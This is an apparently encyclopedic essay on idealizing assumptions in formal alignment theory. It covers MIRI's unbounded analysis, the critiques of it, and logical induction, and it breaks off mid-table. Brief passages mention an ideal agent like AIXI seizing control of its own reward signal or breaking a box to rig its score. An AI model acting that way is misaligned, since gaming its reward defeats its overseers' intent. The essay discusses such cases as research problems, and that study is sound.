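# Idealizing assumptions in formal alignment theory and whether results survive without them

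## What idealizations are and how a theorem can depend on them

Formal alignment theory is the mathematical study of how to make an artificial agent act as its designers or overseers intend. Researchers define a kind of agent and a standard of good behavior, then try to prove that the agent meets the standard, or that it cannot. Typical questions are whether two programs that can read each other's source code will cooperate, and whether an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its behavior. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) introduces both questions to mathematicians with no background in the subject.

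Many proofs in formal alignment theory concern agents that no one could build. Some know every logical consequence of their beliefs, some have unlimited computing power, and some stand outside the world they act on. These assumptions are idealizations. Theorists know they are false of any real system but adopt them because they make a problem solvable or clear. If a conclusion holds only because of an idealization, as it may, it is no guide to agents that people can build.

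### Agents and computation

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Levine's example is a drone that delivers pizza. The drone's policy is the rule, which may involve chance, for choosing its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. A utility function assigns a number to each complete course of events, so that a pizza on the doorstep scores higher than a pizza on the highway. A prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to possible states of the world before an observation, and Bayes's rule uses the observation to update them. The textbook agent then follows the policy with the highest expected utility.

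Levine calls the assumption of unbounded compute a "serious drawback" of this picture. An exact Bayesian update requires summing over every possible state of the world, and exact maximization requires considering every possible future, the number of which grows exponentially with the length of the plan. A drone that has ten actions to choose from at each of fifty steps has 10^50 action sequences to compare. Real agents are bounded agents, meaning that they have limited time and memory.

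Two notions from computer science help describe how close an idealized agent is to one that could be built. A function is computable if some program stops with the right answer on every input, however long that takes. Polynomial time is stricter, requiring the running time to stay below a fixed power of the input's size. On an input of size n = 100, a program that needs n³ steps takes about a millisecond on a machine that does a billion steps a second, while a program that needs 2ⁿ steps would take some 40 trillion years. Polynomial time is the usual formal stand-in for "feasible", though a program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps also qualifies and is useless in practice. Replacing an uncomputable agent with a computable one, or a computable one with a polynomial-time one, makes the agent more realistic, but it is still an idealization.

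### Idealization and what it is not

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes idealizations as deliberate distortions that make something complicated easier to handle, and its examples include omniscient and fully rational agents. The standard example is the frictionless plane, which doesn't exist. In 1638 Galileo published a treatment of bodies moving down a slope that ignored friction. In modern terms, a block on a frictionless slope of angle θ accelerates at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, adds that an idealization usually pushes some quantity to an extreme such as zero or infinity, and that people know from the start that it is false, so pointing this out is not by itself an objection.

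Abstraction, at least on one common account, differs from idealization because it leaves something out without asserting anything false. A description of the block that never mentions its color is incomplete but true.

An approximation is a nearly true statement about the real thing. If a block slides down a 30-degree slope with a coefficient of friction of 0.03, it accelerates at about 4.65 meters per second squared, so the frictionless figure of 4.9 is an approximation that is about 5 percent too high. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealizations by what they refer to. An approximation describes the target system inexactly, while an idealization introduces a second system, here an imaginary frictionless plane, whose properties stand in for those of the target.

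A restriction of scope also differs from an idealization, because it is a true statement about fewer cases. An example is "On 30-degree slopes with a friction coefficient below 0.001, the formula is right to within 0.2 percent."

Norton's distinction matters for agents with infinite resources because a result about an infinitely powerful agent may not hold even approximately for a very powerful one. The step from infinite to merely large needs its own argument each time, as Norton's geometric example shows. If a sphere of radius 1 is stretched along one axis into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The limiting shape is an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2, so the cylinder gives the wrong ratio for very long ellipsoids, however long they are. If the sphere grows into a capsule instead, a cylinder with round caps, the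 ratio does approach 2, and the infinite cylinder gives approximately the right ratio for long capsules.

### Three readings of one assumption

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions on the ground that significant theories tend to have them, and that accurate predictions are the only test that counts. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had run together three sorts of assumption. Take "assume there is no friction":

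- As a negligibility assumption, it means that friction exists but has too small an effect to matter for the purpose at hand.
- As a domain assumption, it means that the theory applies to frictionless planes and makes no claim about others.
- As a heuristic assumption, it means that friction is set aside for now, to simplify the derivation, and comes back in a later version.

These readings need different kinds of support. A negligibility assumption is a factual claim and can be wrong. In an example of Friedman's that Mäki takes up, ignoring air resistance does little harm for a falling cannonball but a great deal for a feather. A domain assumption can't be wrong in this way, but the theory has no real applications if nothing real lies in its domain. The value of a heuristic assumption depends on the later work that removes it.

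The assumption that an agent has unlimited computing power can be read in all three ways. As a domain assumption, it leaves the theory with no actual agents to describe. As a negligibility assumption, it means that limits on computation make no important difference to the conclusion, which someone would have to show. The heuristic reading is the most charitable, but it obliges the theorist to relax the assumption later and check whether the conclusion still holds.

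Musgrave also conjectured that theorists under criticism shift from a negligibility reading of an assumption to a domain reading and then to a heuristic one, without anyone noticing. Such a shift can be legitimate. *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions* (Caamaño Alegre, 2020) recounts how Newton first treated the pull of the planets on one another as too small to matter. Better astronomical observations made that untenable, and the assumption became a first step toward his theory of perturbations, which included the pull.

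The philosopher Ernan McMullin called the deliberate distortions in Galileo's method Galilean idealization, and later writers use the term for an idealization that its users intend to remove. An example from computing is Claude Shannon's starting point for computer chess, a player that can search every line of play. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, doubt that removing an idealization is usually a matter of reversing the steps that introduced it. The omitted factors may be numerous and may depend on one another, and adding them can change the rest of the model. They also cite the philosopher Robert Batterman's remark that there is something paradoxical about justifying an assumption by the prospect of eliminating it. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, would replace the category of heuristic assumptions with "tractability assumptions",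 which people make because they could not solve the problem without them, or not as easily. Using that label seems more candid when nobody yet knows how to do without the assumption.

### If A, then C

A theorem has the form "if A, then C", where A is the set of assumptions and C is the conclusion. When A is false, the theorem is still true, but it gives no reason to believe or disbelieve C. For example, it is true that a heavy block and a light block slide down a ramp together if there is no friction, but this doesn't settle whether one block would arrive first on a rough wooden ramp.

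The condition A in a theorem usually combines several assumptions, and if any one of them is false, the theorem no longer guarantees its conclusion. Caamaño Alegre reports the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's complaint that economic models make so many assumptions (around sixteen in one model of how workers lose their skills) that their results may hold nowhere outside the model.

A proof that uses an assumption A to derive a conclusion C shows only that A, together with the other premises, is sufficient for C. Showing that C needs A requires a case in which the other premises hold but A and C are both false. Until someone finds such a case, C may hold without A even though this proof uses it. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the usual defense of idealized models, which is that an idealization is harmless if it distorts only features irrelevant to what the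 model explains. That standard is reasonable, but the idealized theorem cannot establish that the distorted features are irrelevant, so this has to be shown separately.

Hindriks reconstructs a well-documented case from economics in which a conclusion came under suspicion in this way. In 1957 Robert Solow published a method for measuring productivity growth. The method required the marginal cost of production, which no one can observe directly, so Solow assumed perfect competition, under which marginal cost equals price. By this measure, American productivity rose in booms and fell in recessions. Robert Hall later dropped the assumption and argued that at least part of the pattern was an artifact of it, because firms charge more than marginal cost. But he had to assume instead that productivity growth is constant apart from random noise, which economists who attribute booms to productivity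 shocks would not accept. Another economist, Roeger, then found a method that needs neither assumption.

The same logic limits what pessimists can conclude. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a position paper, correctly argues that solving narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions does not establish general guarantees. But one of the impossibility results it relies on is that finite observations cannot in general certify an AI system's alignment. That result assumes an open-ended or unbounded range of inputs and concerns the worst case, so it may not apply to a particular system with a limited range of inputs.

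### Six outcomes of a relaxation

Relaxing an idealization means replacing it with a weaker or more realistic assumption and checking the result again. Philosophers of science call doing this systematically robustness analysis. There are six possible outcomes, and the sloping plane illustrates most of them. Suppose the plane has friction, with the same coefficient μ for a resting and a sliding block. A sliding block then accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ).

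1. The result holds unchanged. Heavy and light blocks still slide down together, because mass does not appear in the new formula.
2. It holds with a measurable loss. The old value for the acceleration is too high by μg cos θ, and anyone who knows μ can calculate the error.
3. It holds only in the limit. Suppose an observer who was told a coin's bias must now learn it from tosses. The share of heads converges to the true bias with probability 1, but that theorem alone gives no number of tosses after which the estimate is sure to be close. This is an asymptotic result.
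4. It fails, but a new assumption repairs it. On a frictionless plane the slightest tilt sets a resting block moving. With friction that is false, and it becomes true again for slopes steep enough that tan θ exceeds μ.
5. It fails. A block pushed along a level frictionless surface never stops. With any friction at all, a block with starting speed v stops after a distance of v²/(2μg).
6. It becomes undecided. Nobody has a proof of the result under the new assumption, and nobody has a counterexample.

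Four of these outcomes came from relaxing one assumption in one model, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model as a whole survives. Each conclusion has to be checked separately. If a repair introduces a new assumption, that also needs checking, since it may be as unrealistic as the old one.

Relaxing one of a theorem's assumptions may weaken the result by a known amount, while the effect of relaxing another remains unknown. Levine presents a result by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep performing well when someone alters parts of their environment. If the agent always responds with the best possible policy, then in almost all of the decision problems the theorem covers, its behavior determines an exact causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. If the agent's regret (the utility it loses compared with the best policy for the altered environment)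 never exceeds δ, an observer can still recover a model, with an error that is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly while δ is small. But the recovery procedure also assumes unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need with only a sample of the agent's actions.

### The main idealizations

Ideal properties are easy to confuse because the same imaginary agent often has several at once, but they are separate assumptions. FairBot, a program in Levine's survey, cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. It has unlimited computing power, since it may search through proofs of any length. But it is also an embedded agent, a part of the world it reasons about, because its opponent reads its source code and reacts to it. A chess program with ten seconds per move has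 limited computing power but is not embedded, because nothing on the board can alter it.

Unlimited computing power does not guarantee true beliefs. If an agent considers only hypotheses in which a biased coin is fair, no amount of computation will correct the error. An agent that can finish any finite computation may also still not know every logical consequence of its beliefs. It could list the consequences one by one, but if its beliefs include ordinary arithmetic, no program can decide for every sentence whether that sentence will ever appear on the list.

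| Idealization | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | Time and memory never constrain what the agent can calculate. |
| Logical omniscience | The agent gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of what it believes. |
| Cartesian boundary | Only observations and actions cross the line between agent and world. |
| Realizability | The true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. |
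| Unlimited proof search | A program may search proofs of any length, with no proof budget k. |
| Certain proof | Whatever the agent proves is true, with no allowance for error. |
| Perfect predictor | Someone or something foresees the agent's choice without ever being wrong. |
| Exact copy | Another agent runs the same program and makes the same choice. |
| Perfect optimization | The agent finds the best available policy, however hard the search. |
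| Perfect human judgment | The people who oversee or instruct the agent make no mistakes. |

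## The case for solving problems with unlimited computing power first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that theorists should assume unlimited computing power on purpose. His article *Unbounded analysis*, which is roughly a decade old, gives that name to working out what a program would do on a computer too large to exist. A method that works only on such a computer is an unbounded solution to a problem, and one that works on a real computer is a bounded solution. The argument has three steps:

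1. Anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power cannot solve it with less.
2. Nobody can yet write a program that would be a well-behaved AI even on an impossibly large computer.
3. So the gap is conceptual, meaning that people are confused about what the program should compute. The direct way to close it is to carve off pieces of the problem and look for unbounded solutions to them.

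Yudkowsky expects bounded solutions to come later, so his assumption of unlimited computing power is heuristic in Musgrave's sense, and someone has to remove it eventually. He distinguishes it from other unrealistic assumptions, such as an agent that knows its environment perfectly or an environment that waits while the agent thinks. He gives reasons for tolerating those too, but the three steps above concern only computing power.

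### Chess from 1836 to 1997

Yudkowsky's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a famous machine that appeared to play the game. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that Charles Babbage's calculating machine could do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move necessarily follows from the last because the players choose.

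Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess made a point Poe had missed, that a machine doesn't need to know which move will come next if it can go through all of them. The exhaustive method starts from the positions in which the game is over, marks each as a win, a draw or a loss for White, and then works backward. If it is White's turn and some move leads to a win, the position is a win. If every move leads to a loss, it is a loss, and otherwise it is a draw. On Black's turn the same rule applies with the colors reversed. If a game counts as drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, every game ends, so the procedure finishes and gives perfect play. No computer can run it, because with about 30 legal moves per turn, a game of 40 moves a side can go some 10^118 ways.

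In the same paper Shannon went on to describe methods that a machine could run, such as searching a few moves ahead and then counting the pieces. It took 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. One of those ideas was alpha-beta pruning, in which a program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. The program gets the same answer as a full search but examines far fewer positions. Pruning makes sense only as a shortcut through Shannon's tree of moves, so in chess the unbounded solution led toward the bounded one.

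Chess is a favorable example, though, because its rules define winning exactly, while alignment has no agreed definition of success. Shannon also needed only one paper to get from perfect play to an outline of a practical program.

### What infinite computing power can prove

The claim that infinite computing power is at least as good as finite is almost trivially true, since a program that works on a laptop can also run on a larger machine. It is most useful for proving that something is impossible. For example, the one-time pad is a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it. The ciphertext could decrypt to any message of that length, depending on the key. Even an eavesdropper with infinite computing power therefore learns only the message's length, so one with a laptop can't learn more.

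Having an unbounded solution does not necessarily help in finding a practical one. A simple substitution cipher swaps each letter for another, which allows about 4 × 10^26 keys. An infinitely fast computer could try them all and keep the one that produces readable text. A person with a pencil can break the same cipher by guessing that the most common letter stands for E. Nothing in the exhaustive search suggests counting letters, and the search would work just as well on almost any other cipher with a short key. Practical chess programs have the same structure as exhaustive search in chess, but practical codebreaking has almost nothing in common with trying every key. A theorist can't tell from Yudkowsky's first step whether a given alignment problem is more like chess or the cipher.

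Unlimited computing power may also create problems that no real system has. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, defended the method more fully in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), which he posted on the forum LessWrong as So8res. In the comments, Jacob Cannell suggested that vast computing power could make a problem harder, because an agent would use it to extrapolate its model of the world far into the future. The possibilities there branch exponentially, so defining a sensible utility function over all of them becomes almost impossible. Soares replied that one can always leave the extra power unused.

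That answers Cannell, but it helps less with a difficulty that an anonymous commenter raised in the same thread. If two agents both have unlimited running time, neither can in general work out what the other will do. An agent can't avoid this by leaving its own power unused, because the other may still use its own. The commenter blamed the assumption of unlimited computing power for a number of paradoxical theorems and preferred to start with finite resources and take the limit afterward. Working in that order also avoids the problem in Norton's example, where the surface-to-volume ratio of an ellipsoid does not approach that of an infinite cylinder as the ellipsoid gets longer.

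### The program nobody can write

Soares gives an example of a problem that nobody could solve even by brute force. In the version that MIRI (2015) published, the problem is to program a computer the size of Jupiter with the simple goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The computer has internet access, factories and laboratories.

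Some tasks have a known brute-force answer. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the replies. A program could treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard the hypotheses that conflict with its observations, give the simpler remaining ones more weight, and choose the replies with the highest predicted scores. This is a simplified version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reward-maximizing agent. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best-scoring plan would probably be to break it open and rig the score.

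The diamond problem has no score, so the machine would have to look inside its hypotheses and count carbon atoms, but each hypothesis is an arbitrary program with no labeled parts. Even if the atoms could be found, the machine might later adopt a better physics in which protons, neutrons and electrons replace atoms as the basic objects, and its concept of "diamond" would have to keep the same meaning. Soares therefore divided open problems in AI into those that people know how to solve in principle but not in practice, and those that they don't know how to solve even in principle. MIRI worked on the second kind.

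This is good evidence for the second step of the argument as of 2015. But the step depends on the meaning of "well-behaved", which nobody has defined exactly. Donald Hobson, commenting on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), remarked that an empty Python prompt is in a sense already an obedient AI, because it does whatever the user tells it to in Python. The prompt plainly lacks something, but Hobson found it surprisingly hard to say what. That difficulty supports Yudkowsky's diagnosis of confusion, but it also means no one can yet say exactly which program is missing.

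### Working systems without the concept

Large language models are evidence against Soares's inference that people who can't say how to write a program for an arbitrarily large computer probably aren't ready to design a practical program. These models discuss carbon atoms and covalent bonds competently, although no one first devised an algorithm for building world-models that span several levels of description. Engineers trained large networks to predict text, and the networks learned to use such concepts in the process.

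In his exchange with Cannell, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how to build a system that models the world in this way. He expected an explanation, and wondered whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to admit ignorance and add, "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". That answer is close to the truth for today's language models.

Soares has a partial defense, because text prediction can be scored and so is among the problems that people could already solve by brute force. People around MIRI also expected AI capabilities to advance faster than understanding of them. A speaker in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) guessed that the fastest route to general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but argued that a safety-critical system needs a different architecture.

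Soares cited a 2002 experiment to illustrate the danger of building without understanding. Bird and Layzell had used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One design left the board's capacitors unused and instead used the circuit tracks as a radio receiver, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. As Soares pointed out, tests on a simulated board without radio waves would never have revealed this, but neither would a theorem about an idealized board without them.

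Kaj Sotala's comment on the So8res post is the most relevant to the claim that solving unbounded problems is the direct way forward. Sotala granted that surplus computing power might not make a problem literally harder, but thought that assuming it could misdirect researchers. An agent with infinite computing power can derive everything from the lowest level of physics, so it has a single true model of the world, and theorists ask what happens when that model no longer contains carbon atoms. A real system would keep several models and switch between them as needed. Its designers would have to work out how to keep the concept "carbon atom" consistent across the models, a question Sotala thought experimental machine learning was best placed to answer. If Sotala is right, part of the diamond problem is an artifact of the idealization, as part of Solow's productivity pattern may have been.

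Yudkowsky has reasons for the method that do not depend on the three steps. One is that an exact specification makes criticism harder to evade. Hutter had defined AIXI completely, so when critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, no one could reply that they had meant something else. Another is that stronger agents may have fewer quirks. Early chess programs made odd moves that reflected their particular algorithms, while modern ones, to a human observer, just make good moves. The first reason seems solid. The second is an empirical guess that very capable systems will resemble the ideal, and that step from infinite to merely large computing power needs its own argument each time.

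### Two ways to miss the problem

Yudkowsky also describes how the method can fail, for example when the theorist simplifies away the confusing part of the problem. His example is an agent that builds a successor and wants it to keep the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent can easily solve this by simulating everything the successor will do and approving it if the results are good. But this avoids the question the theorist set out to answer, which is how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it can't foresee.

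His remedy is to state what is wrong with the solution as a new requirement. An agent has to be larger than its successor to simulate it exactly, so each generation would be weaker than the last, whereas a self-improving agent needs successors more capable than itself. The new requirement is therefore that the agent can approve a successor on general grounds, without knowing its exact actions. Theorists then moved to agents that search without limit for proofs about their successors. Such agents are still wildly unrealistic, but the problem was no longer easy, because theorists did not know how to make an agent of this kind trust a successor like itself.

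The remedy reliably produces a harder problem, but that problem may be an artifact of using logic. Yudkowsky allows for this possibility and challenges doubters to show how probabilistic reasoning would resolve the problem. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed with a reviewer who expected that principled probabilistic reasoners would not meet an analogous problem. He still valued the work as a way to begin studying the theory of reasoning under limits.

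The other failure is to pack the confusion into a residual term. Theorists can write down a reward-maximizing agent if an impermeable barrier separates it from its environment. If the barrier goes, the agent can take drugs that alter its reasoning or drop an anvil on its own head, and Yudkowsky knew of no unbounded solution for that case. A theorist might then write the value of an action a as

V(a) + R(a),

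where V(a) covers the action's ordinary effects on the environment, sensory input and reward, and R(a) is the expected utility of every effect that changes the agent's own processing or destroys its hardware. The formula looks complete, but no one has said how to compute R(a), so the program would not run even on an infinite computer. The next requirement is obvious enough, namely a procedure for computing R(a).

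Yudkowsky compares this kind of mistake to a theory of chess built on the "ideal goodness" of each move. A programmer could write the code that displays the board and reads the user's moves, using random numbers in place of goodness, and would discover the gap only when writing the module that computes goodness. He thinks people can learn to notice the gap earlier, at a whiteboard, by trying to write pseudocode. In both failures, he says, a warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. This advice is useful, but it is a weak test because a paper can be hard to write and still be about the wrong thing.

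### The funder's doubts

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, reviewed MIRI's work to decide how much to give it. Its four technical advisers and eight outside academics read papers that MIRI had chosen from its "Agent Foundations" agenda, the program of basic theory that Soares was defending. Open Philanthropy concluded that progress had been limited and, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It compared the reviewed output to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. It gave $500,000, after considering about $1.5 million a year. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the strongest AI systems are built with deep learning, so that condition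 looks much closer to being met.

One reviewer complained that an algorithm that enumerates all proofs would grow hopelessly slow before it gave any reasonable probabilities. Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that because existing theories of ideal induction were uncomputable, a computable method was progress even if it took doubly exponential time. Another reviewer cared more about whether a fixed system behaves reasonably than about what it does in the limit. This reviewer's example of good research was work on Q-learning, a common way of training a system by reward. Q-learning systematically overestimates how good the system's situation is, and researchers found a variant that corrects this and improved performance in modern systems. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but expected the machine learning field to do it without MIRI.

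Soares's reply also includes an email in which Yudkowsky said he expected people to first recognize that a problem is open, then solve it assuming unlimited computing power, and "much later" find a version that works with whatever machine learning techniques are then in use. He thought that usable ideas would have very simple cores and that "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later". On this view, most of the intricate proofs in the literature help researchers find those ideas but won't be used in real systems.

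Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) records a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was that an outstanding machine learning researcher had given a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. On balance, the technical advisers' opinions still left the funder skeptical. Daniel Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours studying the agenda for Open Philanthropy, wrote that year that he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real one. He thought the work had about a 10 percent chance of being significantly helpful, and that this justified funding some of it.

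### Whether anyone can test it

In a 2025 essay, Alex Altair renewed the argument in a different form. He found it hard to see how experiments would bear on his work, because powerful agents don't exist yet and existing models don't show what he wants to understand. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it. He compared this to the theory of computation, which mathematicians worked out before anyone had built general-purpose computers.

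An anonymous critic disputed nearly all of this, arguing that people need experiments to find out whether a piece of mathematics describes anything. Humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like and can be studied now, and the critic saw little reason to trust a theory of agency that explained nothing about either. The critic also suspected that computation is unusual in having such a tidy theory, and that people remember the mathematics that turned out useful and forget the rest. That objection also applies to *MIRI's Approach*, where Soares cites the successes of Turing, Church, Kolmogorov and Shannon. The commenter aysja answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that concepts from first-principles thinking, such as Turing machines and information theory, account for a large share of scientific progress. The critic replied that experiments had sorted the good theories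 from the bad.

Altair had also written that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. The commenter gjm doubted this, and dsj recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics. Altair conceded that he wasn't confident. The theory of computation still came before the machines, but Turing's example no longer shows that people can aim such theoretical work at a practical goal.

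Nate Showell compared agent foundations with string theory. In his view, string theorists choose to study energies that no experiment can reach, agent foundations researchers choose to study idealized superintelligences, and neither group makes testable predictions about things that exist. Altair replied that this misdescribed his work and most of the field's. He said he wanted a general theory of agency that would make predictions about current and near-future systems. He explained that by "experiments" he had meant things like training neural networks, and said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality. But after more than three years he had no theory ready to check, and he thought it might take a few more years. Showell answered that he would like to see the predictions, and that the field's persistent failure to produce any had made him doubt that the idealized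 models were relevant.

Cole Wyeth offered one involving Solomonoff induction, an ideal but uncomputable method of prediction that considers every possible program and favors shorter ones. He had predicted that language models, without extra training, would do reasonably well at predicting data drawn from the distribution this method uses, and apparently they do. He called the evidence very loose. The result meets Showell's demand in a small way, but it concerns how systems predict, while the disputed theories are mostly about how they choose.

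Critics also charge that theory from before LLMs assumed a decision procedure that is separable from the agent's knowledge, short enough for people to read, and closer to a simple ideal as the agent grows more capable. In an LLM, a single network holds both the knowledge and whatever makes the decisions, and no one can extract the decision-making part and connect it to another model of the world. Soares's sketch of the diamond machine has separate steps for modeling the world, predicting outcomes and ranking them, but *MIRI's Approach* acknowledges in a footnote that real systems have no such clean separation. Soares also wrote in 2016 that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, so it is unfair to suggest that he expected people to build systems like this. The charge is stronger when it concerns the theory's relevance, because the diamond machine has to find the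 carbon atoms in its world-model, and an LLM's designers can't yet read its knowledge that way.

Other idealizations have drawn a different reply. When one forum commenter described agent foundations as the study of a world with perfect predictors and agents that know their own source code, another replied that only some of the work assumes such things and that a major goal of the field is to find theories that don't. Participants in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* define the field more broadly than the older MIRI work on logic and decision theory. *My research agenda in agent foundations* includes the question of how to tell whether a machine learning system is, or contains, an agent, partly for use in safety evaluations. Such a method would give Showell a prediction about an existing system.

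## Logical omniscience and what replaces it

With logical induction, MIRI tried to remove the assumption that agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of what they believe. Theorists rarely set out to assume this, but it follows from the standard rules for knowledge and probability, each of which looks harmless on its own.

### Why the standard theories require it

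In the logic of knowledge that grew out of Jaakko Hintikka's work in 1962, an agent knows a sentence if the sentence is true in every possible world the agent can't rule out. This makes the agent's knowledge closed under logical consequence. If the agent knows A, and B follows from A, then B is also true in all those worlds, so the agent knows B.

A theory of this kind can't distinguish between logically equivalent sentences either. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from Robert Stalnaker. King William III knew that England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Adding "and it either can or can't avoid a nuclear war with France" to "England can avoid a war with France" produces a logically equivalent sentence, so the standard logic treats him as knowing both. Their repair counts an agent as ignorant of any sentence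 whose topic it does not grasp. This accounts for William III's missing concept, but it still assumes that agents calculate perfectly, because an agent that grasps a topic recognizes every tautology about it, however long.

In probability theory, logical omniscience means giving probability 1 to every theorem and equal probability to equivalent sentences. It follows from the law that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because B is true whenever A is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the 87,653rd digit of pi. A computer can find that digit quickly, so consider instead the sentence D, "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7", which nobody has checked. If D is true, a long enough calculation proves it from the axioms of arithmetic, so under those axioms 1 + 1 = 2 implies D. The law then gives P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(D), so an agent that is certain that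 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of D. If D is false, the same argument applied to its negation requires the agent to give D probability 0. Either way, the agent violates the laws of probability if it gives D the sensible probability of about 10 percent.

The usual defense of those rules is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is sure to lose. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that this standard is too demanding, because the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't. Only a logically omniscient agent is therefore safe from every bookmaker. For example, if an agent sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if D is true, a bookmaker who has done the calculation and found a 7 can buy it and be certain to make 90 cents.

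### Nothing to learn from thinking

A logically omniscient agent can still be uncertain about facts. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an observer who knows a computer's program but may be unsure of its output, either because a coin toss determined the input or because working through the program takes too long. Logical omniscience removes only the second uncertainty, which more thinking would resolve, so the agent would still have to look at the coin to learn the output.

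Unlimited computing power would be enough to calculate the digit of pi, but not to make an agent omniscient about arithmetic.

A logically omniscient agent has nothing to learn from thinking. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. If the axioms settle that conjecture, a logically omniscient agent would already have been certain of the answer, so Zhang's theorem could not have changed its confidence.

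The same gap matters for alignment when an agent has another program's source code and input but no time to run it. A logically omniscient agent assigns probability 1 to the program's actual output without running it, so it does not face Yudkowsky's problem of trusting a successor when the successor is such a program.

### Two early repairs

The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a "slightly more realistic" theory in which an agent's probabilities have to respect only the implications it knows about. The agent has to satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B) only once it discovers that A implies B, so it may give D a probability of 10 percent until it has done the calculation.

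Daniel Garber's 1983 work on the problem started from a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the shift, physicists took this as strong support for his theory. An ideal Bayesian could not have done so, because it would have taken the shift into account long before. Garber answered that Einstein had learned a logical fact, that his theory entails the shift. Garber therefore treated "theory T entails evidence E" as a basic sentence with its own probability, and required that an agent certain of both T and this sentence also be certain of E. His agent was still omniscient about the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

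Both proposals permit uncertainty about logic but give little guidance on how uncertain an agent should be. An agent that has not done the calculation may give D a probability of 10 percent or 99 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to Hacking's approach. They want a principle that would count against 99 percent, at least for an agent that kept making such guesses.

### A market in sentences

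Their idea was to keep the bookmakers but limit how much computing each can do. The set-up has four parts:

1. On each day n, the reasoner states a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence of arithmetic. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The reasoner has to buy and sell at its own prices.
2. A slow process releases theorems. On day n it might release everything that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.
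3. Traders are programs that see the prices and place orders. A trader has to produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.
4. Each day, every trader's holdings are worth various amounts, one for each assignment of "true" and "false" that simple logic allows, given the theorems released so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed figure but rise without limit.

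A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices. Roughly, a trader exploits the prices if it can make unbounded profit with bounded risk.

The continuity rule exists because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other would trade at every price. If a trader's orders must change continuously with the price, there is some price between those where it buys and those where it sells at which it does neither.

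Suppose the reasoner prices φ at 30 cents and "not φ" at 50 cents, for a total of 80 cents. A trader buys one share of each.

| Purchase | Gain if φ is true | Gain if φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| One share of φ at $0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| One share of "not φ" at $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Both | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |

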